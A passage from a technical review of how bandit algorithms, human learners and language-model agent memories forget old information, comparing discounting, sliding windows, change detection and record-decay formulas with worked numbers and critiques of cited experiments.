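| Algorithm | Rounds spent on the worse action | Reward lost in 10,000 constant rounds | Reward lost with the drop halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB without forgetting | 1% | 19 | about 730 |
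| Sliding-Window UCB, w = 303 | 10% | 206 | at most 270 |
| Discounted UCB, γ = 0.995 | 24% | 490 | about 500 |

In about 3,600 of the last 5,000 rounds, the agent without forgetting takes the action whose reward fell. The change adds almost nothing to discounted UCB's losses, but only because they were already so large.

Most of the difference between the two forgetting algorithms comes from Discounted UCB's doubled bonus. If Discounted UCB used the sliding-window algorithm's bonus formula, it would spend 13% of its rounds on the worse action. If its own bonus were a fifth as large, it would spend 3.5%. The number of rounds lost to retries therefore depends on the size of the bonus as well as the decay rate.

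In *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting*, Russac, Faury and colleagues (2021) ran a simulation of 8,000 rounds with one abrupt change halfway. In each round, the agent chose among 50 random actions, each described by two numbers that determined its reward. They divided the exploration bonus by five for every algorithm to speed up learning. Over 200 runs, the algorithms with discounting, which had a memory length of 400 rounds, did worse than the others before the change. After it, the algorithms that kept all past data had much larger losses than those with discounting.

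### Why no algorithm avoids this cost

Garivier and Moulines prove that if an algorithm has regret R when rewards are constant, there is a changing environment in which its regret is at least on the order of T/R. In their proof, an action that the agent rarely tries temporarily becomes the best.

Suppose there are a million rounds and one action gives 0.2 less reward per round than the best action. An agent that tries it 100 times loses only 20 in total. But those trials are 10,000 rounds apart on average, so the action could become better than the other by 0.2 for 10,000 rounds while the agent tried it about once, and the agent would lose about 2,000. An agent that tries the action 1,000 times loses 200 if nothing changes, and the longest change it is likely to miss lasts about 1,000 rounds, so it would lose about 200 there too. The two losses balance when the number of trials is about √T,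 where T is the number of rounds, so no algorithm can keep both below the order of √T.

UCB without forgetting is far from this balance. Its regret grows only with ln T when rewards are constant, so in at least one changing environment its regret must be at least on the order of T/ln T, which is nearly linear. It also retries worse actions less often over time. In the example with success rates of 60% and 40%, it tries the worse action about once every 550 rounds near round 10,000, and about once every 70,000 near round 1,000,000.

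### A comparison in which Discounted UCB did badly

*An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (Chen, 2025) compared these algorithms on simulations built from real data. One simulation drew its rewards from film ratings by nine groups of users, and the other from clicks on 80 items in an online fashion store. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds. The rewards stayed constant, changed abruptly four times, or changed gradually during two periods. The table gives the average regret over three runs for the constant and abrupt cases.

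| Algorithm | Ratings, constant | Ratings, abrupt | Clicks, constant | Clicks, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB without forgetting | 4,718 | 5,763 | 2,175 | 2,180 |
| Discounted UCB | 5,289 | 6,377 | 2,183 | 2,189 |
| Sliding-Window UCB | 1,525 | 4,299 | 2,157 | 1,772 |

Discounted UCB's regret grew linearly even when the rewards were constant. Chen calls this a fundamental failure of learning and explains that discounting stops the exploration bonus from shrinking to zero, so the agent keeps trying poor actions.

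The explanation is right, and the same effect produces the 24% in the example above. But the click data, which Chen treats as the decisive evidence, don't show that discounting caused the poor results, because UCB without forgetting did just as badly there. The average loss was about 0.022 per round, so the differences between items were tiny. If UCB spread 100,000 rounds evenly over 80 items, each would have 1,250 trials and a bonus of about 0.1 (assuming a multiplier of 1, since Chen doesn't give it). That is still several times the average loss, so the bonus mostly determines the choice. On the ratings, Discounted UCB's regret was 571 higher than that of UCB without forgetting, but the standard deviations were 530 and 628, so with three runs each the difference could be chance.

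Chen also doesn't state the value of γ. In the theory, γ depends on the number of rounds, T, and the number of changes. If nothing changes, the right value is γ = 1, which turns Discounted UCB into ordinary UCB. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) shows that, for the related problems it studies, γ = 1 − 1/T gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when there is almost no change. If γ stays fixed as T grows, regret grows linearly. Chen acknowledges part of this, noting that a γ of 0.9999 would make the algorithm behave much like ordinary UCB but adapt very slowly.

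Tuning would not have made Discounted UCB perform well on the click data, though. For 100,000 rounds and four changes, Garivier and Moulines's formula gives γ = 0.9984, or a memory length of 632 rounds. Spread over 80 items, that is equivalent to about eight trials per item, far too few to detect differences of a few percentage points. A short memory therefore makes it hard to choose among many similar actions.

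The sliding window in this comparison also differs from the standard one. Chen gives each action its own window, which holds that action's latest rewards however old they are. An unused action's records therefore never expire, so forgetting no longer prompts the agent to retry it. The agent loses less reward this way when nothing changes. The design also did little harm in the abrupt tests, where the two best actions swapped rewards with the two worst, so the agent could see the leading action's rewards drop. If a neglected action improved while the leader stayed good, an agent with these windows might never notice.

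Chen set the window length using the true number of changes, and says that a real system wouldn't have this advantage. The sliding window beat UCB without forgetting by a factor of three even when ratings were constant. Forgetting can't improve the estimates when nothing changes, so the window probably did better because it explored less.

### Whether a fixed window does better

A standard window, which all actions share, has the same problem as a fixed discount factor. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that when rewards are constant and the window covers at most half the run, the regret of Sliding-Window UCB can be at least

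(K − 1) T ln w / (6Δw)

provided that the difference Δ between the best action and the rest isn't too small for the window. With w fixed, this is linear in T. For two actions with Δ = 0.5 and a window of 303, it comes to at least 63 per 10,000 rounds, however long the agent runs. (Their version of the algorithm uses a larger bonus, with ξ = 2.)

A window that grows with T avoids linear regret, but Mendelson and Tadmor show that it still falls short of the best possible result. For every window length, there is an environment with at most one change in which the regret is at least

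(K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3) / 20

or T/20 if that is smaller. A short window does badly when rewards are constant and the actions differ only slightly, because the agent keeps discarding the evidence that separates them. A long window can hold the agent on a poor choice after a change.

They construct a case of the second kind with two actions and a window of 303 rounds. Both actions give a reward of 0 for the first 32 rounds, so the agent tries each 16 times. From then on, one action gives 1 and the other gives 0.845. If the agent happens to try the lesser action first, that action's average reward rises by more than its bonus shrinks. The better action still has a record of 16 zeros, so the agent stays with the lesser one until the zeros begin to leave the window, after round 304. By then it has missed about 42 in total reward. Without a window, a similar change can keep the agent on the lesser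 action until the end of the run.

Other algorithms do better on this class of problems, but only in very long runs. EXP3.S chooses actions at random, with odds that grow exponentially with each action's estimated reward, and gives every action a minimum probability. With no more than one change, its regret is at most on the order of √(KT ln(KT)). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the lower limit for the window is only 61, and in Garivier and Moulines's simulations both UCB algorithms with forgetting beat a tuned EXP3.S.

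A regret of order T^(2/3) is consistent with Garivier and Moulines's √(mT ln T) because their guarantee assumes a fixed Δ. Russac and colleagues removed this assumption and obtained a bound of order m^(1/3)T^(2/3) for the window, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. In the worst case, the differences between actions are just too small to detect within one window. Averaging over w rounds leaves an error of about 1/√w, so the agent can lose about that much in every round, or T/√w in total. Each change can add as much as w to this loss. The combined loss, T/√w + mw, is smallest when w is of order (T/m)^(2/3), where it is of order m^(1/3)T^(2/3).

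### Gradual change

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi introduced the variation budget for bandits in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014). They found that when rewards drift, the best achievable regret grows as V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V is the budget and T is the number of rounds. Simulations with rewards that rose and fell in waves supported this. With a fixed budget, ten times as many rounds bring about 4.6 times the regret. If rewards keep drifting at a steady pace, the budget grows in proportion to T. Every algorithm then has linear regret, according to their earlier paper *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013), so linear regret alone doesn't prove that an algorithm is faulty.

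Wei and Srivastava explain the limit by constructing a difficult case. Suppose there are two actions, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 3.2, enough for four large changes of 0.8 each. The hardest way to spend it is on many small changes. The run divides into about 37 periods of 269 rounds, and in each period one action is better by only 0.086. By the time the agent has enough evidence to tell which one, the period is nearly over. The loss is on the order of 23 per period, or about 860 in total. For four abrupt changes, the corresponding figure √(KmT) is about 280. (Both leave out constant factors.)

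Wei and Srivastava compare three ways to forget under a variation budget. The first erases everything every K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3) rounds, which is 269 in the example. The second uses a sliding window of the same length, and the third is Discounted UCB with that memory length. They prove that periodic resetting and the sliding window both match the best possible growth rate, while their upper bound for Discounted UCB is larger by a factor of ln T.

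They say this factor arises because discounting never cuts off old data completely. With a memory length of 269, a reward from 800 rounds ago still has 5% of the weight of a new one. The agent's estimates therefore include drift from several memory lengths back. A reset removes all the old data at once, but the agent then has to relearn every action, and regret builds up quickly just after each reset.

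The comparison is somewhat unfair to discounting. Wei and Srivastava based resetting and the sliding window on MOSS, a refinement of UCB with a better guarantee when rewards are constant, but used ordinary UCB for discounting. The factor of ln T also appears only in an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that Discounted UCB loses more. In their simulations, with three actions and 500 runs per algorithm, all three methods beat two algorithms from the EXP3 family, and the two based on MOSS did best.

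Discounting also needs less memory, because it stores two numbers per action while a sliding window keeps every reward from the last w rounds. This advantage also holds when actions have features, such as the topic and length of an article, and the agent learns how those features affect the reward. For such problems, *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) describes a discounting algorithm whose memory use and computation per round stay constant however long it runs. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) for a fixed number of abrupt changes and T^(3/4) for a fixed amount of drift.

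Most of these settings require the designer to know the number of changes or the variation budget in advance, unless the agent's method finds the rate itself.

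## Setting the decay rate when the pace of change is unknown

If a reward drifts at a steady, known pace, a formula gives the best decay rate. If the pace is unknown, an agent can estimate the decay rate, choose it by trial and error, or keep all its past observations until it detects a change. None of these methods works unless the agent keeps trying actions that look worse.

### The best rate for a steady drift

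Suppose an action's true reward moves by a random amount with variance v at each step, and the agent observes it with added noise of variance s. The best estimator for this case is the Kalman filter, a standard tool in engineering. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, set out its equations. The filter keeps an estimate of the reward and the variance w of that estimate's error. Drift raises this variance to w + v before the next observation. The estimate then moves toward the new reward by the fraction

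α = (w + v)/(w + v + s)

and the error variance falls to (1 − α)(w + v). This is the recency-weighted average with a step size, the Kalman gain, that depends on how uncertain the estimate is.

The gain eventually settles. At that point the variance after each update equals the variance before it, so w = (1 − α)(w + v), which works out to αs. Put this into the formula for α and write λ for v/s, the drift variance divided by the noise variance:

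α = (α + λ)/(α + λ + 1), which simplifies to α² + λα − λ = 0

The positive solution is

α = (−λ + √(λ² + 4λ))/2

At λ = 0.01 the best rate is about 0.095, and at λ = 0.0001 it is about 0.01. For small λ the best rate is close to √λ, so when the drift variance is 100 times smaller, the best rate is about 10 times lower.

An agent that starts with no knowledge gives its first reward a weight of 1, the second about 1/2 and the third about 1/3, so its estimate starts close to a plain average. This weight, the step size, stops shrinking once it reaches the steady value. If there is no drift, the estimate remains a plain average.

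The rate doesn't have to be exact. For any constant α, the same equations give a long-run error variance of s((1 − α)²λ + α²)/(α(2 − α)):

| Decay rate | Error variance at λ = 0.0001 | Error variance at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010s | 0.50s |
| 0.03 | 0.017s | 0.17s |
| 0.1 | 0.053s | 0.095s |

Using the best rate for one environment in the other makes the error variance about five times larger than necessary. A rate of 0.03 keeps the error variance below twice the minimum in both environments, so a designer who knows only that λ lies in this range can do reasonably well with a rate in the middle.

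The formula assumes that the agent observes an action's reward at every step. If the agent doesn't take an action for 50 steps at λ = 0.01, the drift adds 0.5s to the error variance. The next reward should then get a weight of 37%, but a recency-weighted average with a constant step size still gives it 9.5%.

### Telling drift from noise

An agent that doesn't know v and s has to estimate them from its rewards. Drift and noise both make rewards harder to predict, but the agent should forget faster when there is more drift and slower when there is more noise. Suppose the change from one reward to the next has a variance of 1. If this is all drift (v = 1), only the latest reward matters and the best rate is 1. If it is all noise (s = 0.5), the best long-run rate is 0.

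The order of the rewards distinguishes noise from drift. Under pure noise, an unusually high reward tends to be followed by a lower one, so successive changes in reward have a correlation of −1/2, while under pure drift they are uncorrelated. A rule based only on the size of the errors can't tell noise from drift. If an agent's test suite became less reliable, such a rule would make the agent forget faster when it should average over more results.

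*On Adaptive Estimation for Dynamic Bernoulli Bandits* (2017) tested algorithms that adjust how fast they forget as they run. In 100 runs of a simulation closely modeled on Garivier and Moulines's, with two abrupt changes, three of the adaptive algorithms did much better than standard methods. Of two adaptive versions of UCB, one did about as well as Sliding-Window UCB and the other did slightly worse than UCB without forgetting, so an adaptive rate doesn't guarantee an improvement even in a simple case.

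### Choosing the window with a second bandit

*Hedging the Drift* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) describes a method called bandit-over-bandit, in which the agent finds a good window by trial and error. The method treats the choice of window as a separate bandit problem.

For a run of 10,000 rounds in which two numbers describe each action, the formulas give 50 blocks of 200 rounds and seven candidate windows of 1, 2, 5, 14, 34, 82 and 200 rounds. At the start of each block, EXP3, a simpler relative of EXP3.S, picks one of the seven windows. Sliding-Window UCB then starts without any data and uses that window for the whole block. The more reward the block brings, the more likely EXP3 is to pick the same window again.

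Only one window runs at a time, and each block must start fresh. Otherwise, a window's reward would depend partly on data the agent gathered under earlier windows, and EXP3's guarantee doesn't allow for that dependence.

If V is the variation budget, regret grows at most on the order of

V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + T^(3/4)

ignoring logarithms and the number of features. The first term is the best possible growth rate for an agent that knows V. The second is the price of finding the window. At 10,000 rounds it comes to 1,000, and it exceeds the first term unless V is above 10.

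Learning the window this way hurts performance. EXP3 has to pick some windows at random to explore, and with only 50 blocks to learn from, the formula sets that share at about 40%. The agent also relearns every action 50 times, once per block, even if nothing has changed. In a calm environment, even the longest candidate window is too short, because the best window at V = 1 would be about 740 rounds.

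A designer could instead ignore V and fix the window at a length proportional to T^(2/3). Cheung and colleagues show that regret then grows at most as (V + 1)T^(2/3). With constants left out, this bound is lower than the one for bandit-over-bandit if V is below about 2.5. The adaptive method is worth using mainly when rewards change a lot or the run is very long.

### Detecting changes and restarting

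An agent can also keep all its data until it detects a change, then discard it all at once. *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) proposed an algorithm of this kind called AdSwitch. It was the first to guarantee nearly optimal regret without needing the number of changes in advance.

When there are two actions, AdSwitch alternates between them until their average rewards differ by more than chance would explain. It then mostly takes the better one, but occasionally alternates between both again to check whether the difference has changed. If it has, AdSwitch starts a new episode from scratch.

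Deciding how often to check, and for how long, is difficult. A change of size d takes about 1/d² trials to confirm, so small changes need long checks. Auer and colleagues start a check for changes of size d with a probability proportional to d/√T, which makes long checks rarer. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 rounds if the second action is worse by 0.125, leaving out constants and logarithms.

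| Size of change | Average wait for a check | Trials of the worse action per check | Reward lost to checks if nothing changes | Reward lost before a check finds the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 rounds | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 400 rounds | 16 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.125 | 800 rounds | 64 | 100 | 100 |

The last column is the same in every row because a smaller change causes a smaller loss per round but takes longer to detect. The agent can mostly ignore changes much smaller than 0.125, since they couldn't make the second action the better one.

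AdSwitch also adapts to the pace of change. The probability of a check grows with the square root of the episode number, so checks are twice as frequent in the fourth episode as in the first.

Auer, Chen and colleagues (2019) say in *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information* that the trials within a check have to come close together. An ordinary exploration floor spreads them out. At a floor of 1%, collecting 64 trials takes about 6,400 rounds, and a change could begin and end in that time.

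With K actions and m changes over T rounds, AdSwitch's regret grows at most on the order of √(K(m + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. Those factors are large, so the guarantee is mainly relevant to runs much longer than 10,000 rounds. The version for K actions multiplies the trials per check by 2 ln T, so in a run of 10,000 rounds, checking for a change of 0.125 takes 1,179 trials of the worse action.

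### Counting only the changes that matter

Many changes don't require a restart. If the best action still succeeds 60% of the time and another falls from 30% to 10%, the agent should carry on as before. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) therefore counts only significant shifts. An action becomes unsafe once always taking it over some interval of n rounds would have led to regret of at least √(Kn), where K is the number of actions. A significant shift occurs when every action has become unsafe since the last significant shift.

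With two actions, one that earns 0.2 less reward per round than the other becomes unsafe after about 50 rounds, and one that earns 0.05 less becomes unsafe after about 800. So if the other action overtakes the best one by 0.2 for 40 rounds and then falls back, this does not count as a shift. An agent that ignored the change would lose only 8 in total reward.

The META algorithm drops actions that look unsafe and restarts when none are left. To detect when a dropped action has recovered, it schedules replays, during which it again tries all the actions at random. The schedule closely resembles that of AdSwitch. After 10,000 rounds without a restart, a replay of 4 rounds begins about once every 200 rounds and one of 64 rounds about once every 800. META compares the actions' rewards with each other rather than with their own past values, so it doesn't react when all the rewards rise or fall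 together.

META's regret grows at most as √(K(m + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors, where m counts only significant shifts. In an environment with 99 changes, of which only three are significant, this bound is a fifth of what it would be if every change counted. META does not need to know m or the variation budget. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) independently proved a similar guarantee in terms of the number of times the best action changes.

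The logarithms again make the guarantee weak for short runs. The main theorem's bound includes a factor of (ln T)³, which is about 780 at 10,000 rounds. Suk and Kpotufe describe a modified version with smaller factors. With two actions, no shifts and an unknown constant set to 1, the modified version's bound is about 3,200 for 10,000 rounds.

### Why the agent has to keep checking

Every method so far spends some rounds on actions that look worse, because an unused action produces no new rewards to weigh, whatever the decay rate.

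Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, calculates what this costs when everything else is as easy as possible. Suppose that one action always gives 0.5 and another gives 0.25, both without noise. The agent knows this, and also knows that the second action may at some point rise to 0.75. A single trial after the rise would reveal it, so the agent needs no averaging and no memory of old rewards. It only has to decide how often to look. Over 10,000 rounds, a constant probability of looking gives these losses:

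| Share of rounds spent looking | Loss if nothing changes | Average loss before finding an early rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | up to 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 250 |
| 1% | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 250 | 2.5 |

Zhang proves that no strategy can beat this trade-off by more than a constant factor. If any one of ten such alternatives might improve, finding the right one takes ten times as long at the same rate of looking. Garivier and Moulines had already proved a similar trade-off for noisy rewards, and Zhang's result shows that noise isn't the cause of the trade-off.

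The guarantees of AdSwitch and META are optimal for the worst case with a given number of changes, but even with no changes they allow regret of order √T. If rewards have no noise and the agent knows they will never change, one trial of each action is enough to find the best one. Zhang proves that an agent without a known variation budget must, in some environment, do worse than the best guarantee for a known budget by a factor that grows as (T/K)^(1/4), which doubles when the run becomes 16 times longer.

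Two other papers relax the problem. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) presents an algorithm that competes with both the best single action and the best changing sequence. It works only without noise, and the designer has to supply the number of changes. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) considers an agent that only needs an action whose reward is above some acceptable level. If rewards are constant and such an action exists, the agent's total regret can stay below a fixed limit however long it runs. One change is generally enough to rule this out, although regret then grows only logarithmically with T.

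The agent can make fewer checks if changes show up in the action it is already taking. Zhang cites an algorithm, ADR-bandit, that keeps its regret logarithmic when rewards are constant and still handles changes that affect all actions together. A software update that slows down every tool would be such a change, but an improvement in one unused tool would not.

### Do people learn faster when conditions change often?

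When a learner finds out what reward every option would have given, it doesn't need to explore, so an experimenter can study the learning rate separately from exploration. *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) used such a task to test whether people adjust their learning rate to the pace of change.

Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle. One color was correct on each trial, and each rectangle showed how many points it was worth if correct. After each choice, participants saw which color had been correct. In the stable phase, blue had a 75% chance of being correct for 120 trials. In the volatile phase, which lasted 170 trials, one color had an 80% chance of being correct, and the favored color switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants had the volatile phase first.

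Behrens and colleagues fitted a recency-weighted average to each person's choices in the later part of each phase. The fitted learning rate was higher in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91, two-sided p ≈ 0.01). In a second experiment, done in a brain scanner with only 60 trials per phase, the difference was just a trend.

They also compared the participants with a Bayesian learner, which estimates both the probability of blue and how quickly that probability is changing. Its learning rate follows from the outcomes alone and isn't fitted to anyone's choices. The last column of the table covers trials on which the two options had nearly the same expected value.

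| Model | Choices predicted correctly | Close choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learner | 87% | 76% |
| One fitted learning rate per person | 85% | 69% |
| Two fitted learning rates per person | 86% | 73% |

The Bayesian learner's advantage is small over all trials because most of the choices were easy, but it is clearer on the close ones. The Bayesian learner also had fewer fitted parameters.

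Several later experiments found the same effect. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate was 0.39 without volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. These rates correspond to memory lengths of about 2.6, 1.8 and 1.3 trials. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards and punishments* found that people can use different rates for gains and losses in the same task, with the higher rate for whichever is more volatile. (Some memory systems for language-model agents go further and learn a decay rate for each record.)

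However, *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the evidence equivocal, since some experiments have found lower learning rates in more volatile environments. According to *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, closer analyses found that learning rates change with the time since the last reversal. A volatile phase contains more reversals, so its average learning rate could be higher even if people learn faster only briefly after each one.

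Piray and Daw's more basic objection is that these experiments varied the pace of change but not the noise. They couldn't have varied the noise separately with outcomes that are either right or wrong, because the probability of such an outcome also fixes its variance. A person who mistakes noise for change could therefore look like someone who responds correctly to volatility.

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, varied volatility and noise separately. Seventy people completed six blocks of 60 trials, choosing between two shapes whose gains and losses could take many values. Learning rates rose with volatility, as in the earlier work. More noise should have lowered them, but it had no consistent effect, and it raised them when volatility was low.

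To find out why, Pulcu and Browning built a Bayesian model that estimated both noise and volatility, then impaired it in different ways. The intact model lowered its learning rate when noise increased. A version that couldn't adjust to changes in noise at all treated noise as volatility and raised its learning rate much more than people did. The version that matched people most closely tracked both quantities but could distinguish only a few levels of each. It also fitted people's choices better than models with fitted learning rates. People apparently try to separate noise from change, but their estimates are too coarse, so they forget too quickly when outcomes are merely noisy.

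## Ageing, expiry and deletion in the memories of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model learns mostly by writing text, and each written record is either in the model's context or absent from it. Decay therefore changes which records the agent retrieves and which it keeps. In a bandit algorithm, by contrast, decay discounts numbers, and the effect on the next choice is easy to calculate. Most of the rules in use for language-model agents lower a record's weight with age or disuse. In the experiments so far, these rules have mattered less than which records the agent stores in the first place and whether those records lead to correct results when it reuses them.

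### How an agent reuses a finished task

When an agent finishes a task, it can store the request together with what it did, such as the code it wrote. When a new request arrives, the memory system compares it with the stored ones, usually using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system puts the few closest records into the language model's context as worked examples, and the language model reads them before writing its own solution.

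Ida (2026), in the reading-group slides *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, contrasts agent memory with two older techniques, document search and putting examples into a prompt. An agent with memory writes its own, partly wrong output back into the store it will later read from, whereas document search reads from a store that the model never changes, and people choose prompt examples by hand.

The most detailed experiment on this loop is in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Three of its agents do practical work: one writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. They retrieve four, one and three records from memory per task, respectively. In the preprint, they worked through 2,392, 2,000 and 1,200 tasks, starting with 100 to 180 correct records. Most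 runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

Xiong and colleagues found that when a new request closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output often closely resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. As the driving agent's memory grew, it retrieved situations more similar to the current one, and its plans moved closer to the retrieved plans. This correlation alone doesn't prove imitation, because similar situations also call for similar plans.

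Two further tests give stronger evidence because they changed the examples while keeping the tasks the same. In one, the driving agent retrieved the same records, but with the human driver's actual path in place of the stored plan. Its performance improved immediately under every storage rule. In the other, random errors in the initial records made performance fall quickly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added nothing to its memory.

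### How errors spread through a memory

Imitation makes a wrong record dangerous because the agent may copy it, store the result and later copy that too. A simplified calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent retrieves one record per task. It succeeds 50% of the time if the record is correct and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If it stores only successes, every new record is correct and the success rate stays at 50%. If it stores everything, the share of correct records eventually equals the success rate s, so

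s = 0.5s + 0.1(1 − s)

which gives s = 17%. With a judge that accepts all successes and half the failures, s settles at 27%. The agent's ability is the same in all three cases.

Xiong and colleagues compared several storage rules. A fixed memory adds nothing to its initial records. The strict rule, a stand-in for careful human checking, stores an output only if it matches the known answer. An intermediate rule lets a language model decide what to store. The table gives the success rates that Ida reports from the version of the paper published at the ACL conference.

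| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (fixed memory) | 16.8% | 40.1% | 71.5% |
| Everything | 13.1% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| What GPT-4o-mini accepts | 26.2% | 36.9% | 74.0% |
| What GPT-4.1-mini accepts | 32.2% | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| What a specially trained GPT-4.1-mini accepts | 34.7% | 47.4% | 79.5% |
| Only correct outputs | 38.5% | 51.0% | 85.4% |

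Storing everything was worse than storing nothing in all three tasks. A better judge generally helped, though on intrusion detection the untrained GPT-4.1-mini did worse than the older GPT-4o-mini. The trained judge learned from 300 labeled examples of right and wrong outputs for its task.

The preprint's figures for health records are nearly the same as the other version's: 13.0% with everything stored, 16.9% with fixed memory and 38.9% with strict selection. Its intrusion-detection figures are very different, with strict selection reaching only 63.3%, so results from the two versions shouldn't be mixed for that task.

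The health-record agent also shows that a memory can be useful even when most of its records are wrong. In the preprint, a lenient judge accepted a record whenever the agent signalled that it had finished. The store grew from 100 to 1,881 records, while only 31.4% of the agent's answers were right. At least 58% of the added records must therefore have been wrong, yet the agent did almost twice as well as with the fixed memory. Even a record with a wrong answer may have contained code that found the right tables.

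The published version adds an artificial task in which an agent estimates the value of a hidden linear function from examples. An estimate counts as correct if its error is at most 1. When the agent stored only correct estimates, it succeeded 71.0% of the time, versus 67.5% with fixed memory. Raising the error limit for storage to 1.6 lowered the success rate to 63.2%, so also storing slightly incorrect estimates can make an agent perform worse than it would with fixed memory.

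The driving agent with strict selection eventually did slightly better with its own plans than with the human paths. Ida suggests that human driving isn't always the best example. In the artificial task, where the true answer is exact, the agent never did better with its own records than with the true answers.

### Formulas for age and disuse

The best-known scoring rule comes from Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation in which a language model played 25 residents of a small town. It ranks each memory by the sum

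recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of simulated hours since the agent last retrieved the memory, which gives a half-life of about 138 hours. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10, and relevance is the memory's similarity to the current situation. The program rescales each part so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest 1. Simsek (2026) notes in *When to Forget* that the importance rating stays as it was when the agent wrote the memory, whatever happens later.

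The rescaling weakens the effect of the decay rate. The most recently used memory always gets a recency of 1 and the least recently used gets 0, whether the half-life is a day or a year. The rate only affects where the other memories fall between 0 and 1.

Weibull decay lets the fraction that a record loses change with its age:

weight after time t = exp(−(t/η)^k)

Here η sets the time scale and k sets the shape; k = 1 gives ordinary exponential decay. The table compares three shapes, all with a half-life of 30 days.

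| Age of the record | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 72% | 85% | 96% |
| 30 days | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90 days | 30% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 180 days | 18% | 2% | practically 0 |

A small k suits a store in which many notes become useless within days but the rest, such as facts about a user, tend to last. A large k suits notes with a fairly predictable lifetime, such as the plan for a two-week project. A designer therefore can't work out from the half-life alone how much influence a three-month-old note still has.

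*CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) uses a simpler rule. Each round of conversation multiplies every record's weight by 0.99. If a record matches the user's message, based on similar meaning and shared keywords, its weight also rises by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. The system ranks records by weight times similarity. Lai also tried a small neural network that chose a separate decay factor for each record. In a test with 14 records and 20 rounds, the average weight was 0.23 with the learned factors and 0.94 with the fixed one.

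Lai concludes that the network had too little training data. But the network's output could only range from 0.80 to 0.99, so it could never set a slower decay than the fixed rule, which almost guaranteed lower weights. The test also measured only weights, not answers. It is therefore weak evidence on whether learning a decay rate for each record can work.

In the same paper, Lai also compared the system with a baseline that multiplied weights by exp(−0.01Δt), where Δt is elapsed time. After 100 rounds, the average weight was 0.115 for the baseline and 0.62 for Lai's system. Lai attributes the baseline's low average to exponential decay, but exp(−0.01t) and 0.99^t are almost the same curve, at 0.368 and 0.366 after 100 steps. A likelier cause is that the program applied the factor in every round while measuring Δt from the last match, an easy mistake that makes the losses compound. After 20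 rounds without a match, the weight would be exp(−0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 20)), or 12%, of its starting value instead of 82%.

*Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) deliberately builds in this kind of acceleration. It arranges the steps of a long task as a tree of subtasks and actions. A successful action starts with a score of 0.75 and a failed one with 0.30. Before each step, a language model selects which records to show the agent. If a record is available but not selected, the system multiplies its score by c^m, where c is the share kept after one miss and m is the number of consecutive misses, up to a maximum. Selecting the record resets m to zero. Unavailable records keep their scores, so time alone has no effect.

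With c = 0.95 and no maximum, a record keeps 46% of its score after the selector passes over it five times in a row, and 6% after ten. A constant 5% loss each time would leave 60% after ten. The system hides a branch of the tree when its combined score drops below 0.10. A branch with only successful actions drops below this limit after nine misses in a row, and a branch with only failed actions starts below it.

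Rana, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Oblivion*, apply decay to groups of records on the same topic. A group's retention after n turns without use is

exp(−n/S), with S = (U + F + ε)T

where U estimates how useful the group has been, F is how often the agent uses it, T sets the overall speed and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At T = 10, a group with U = 0.8 and F = 0.7 has a half-life of about 10 turns, while one with U = 0.2 and F = 0.1 has a half-life of about 2. Low retention makes records less likely to stay in the agent's working memory, but the system never deletes them, so a later search can bring them back.

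### How use keeps a mediocre record alive

All these rules except plain Weibull decay renew a record when it is used, just as continued use keeps an ant trail alive long after the first pheromone has evaporated. Under Lai's rule, each match returns a record to full weight if 0.99^m + 0.2 is at least 1, where m is the number of rounds between matches. This holds for any m up to 22, so a record that matches a message every 20 rounds can stay near full weight forever, even if it has never helped.

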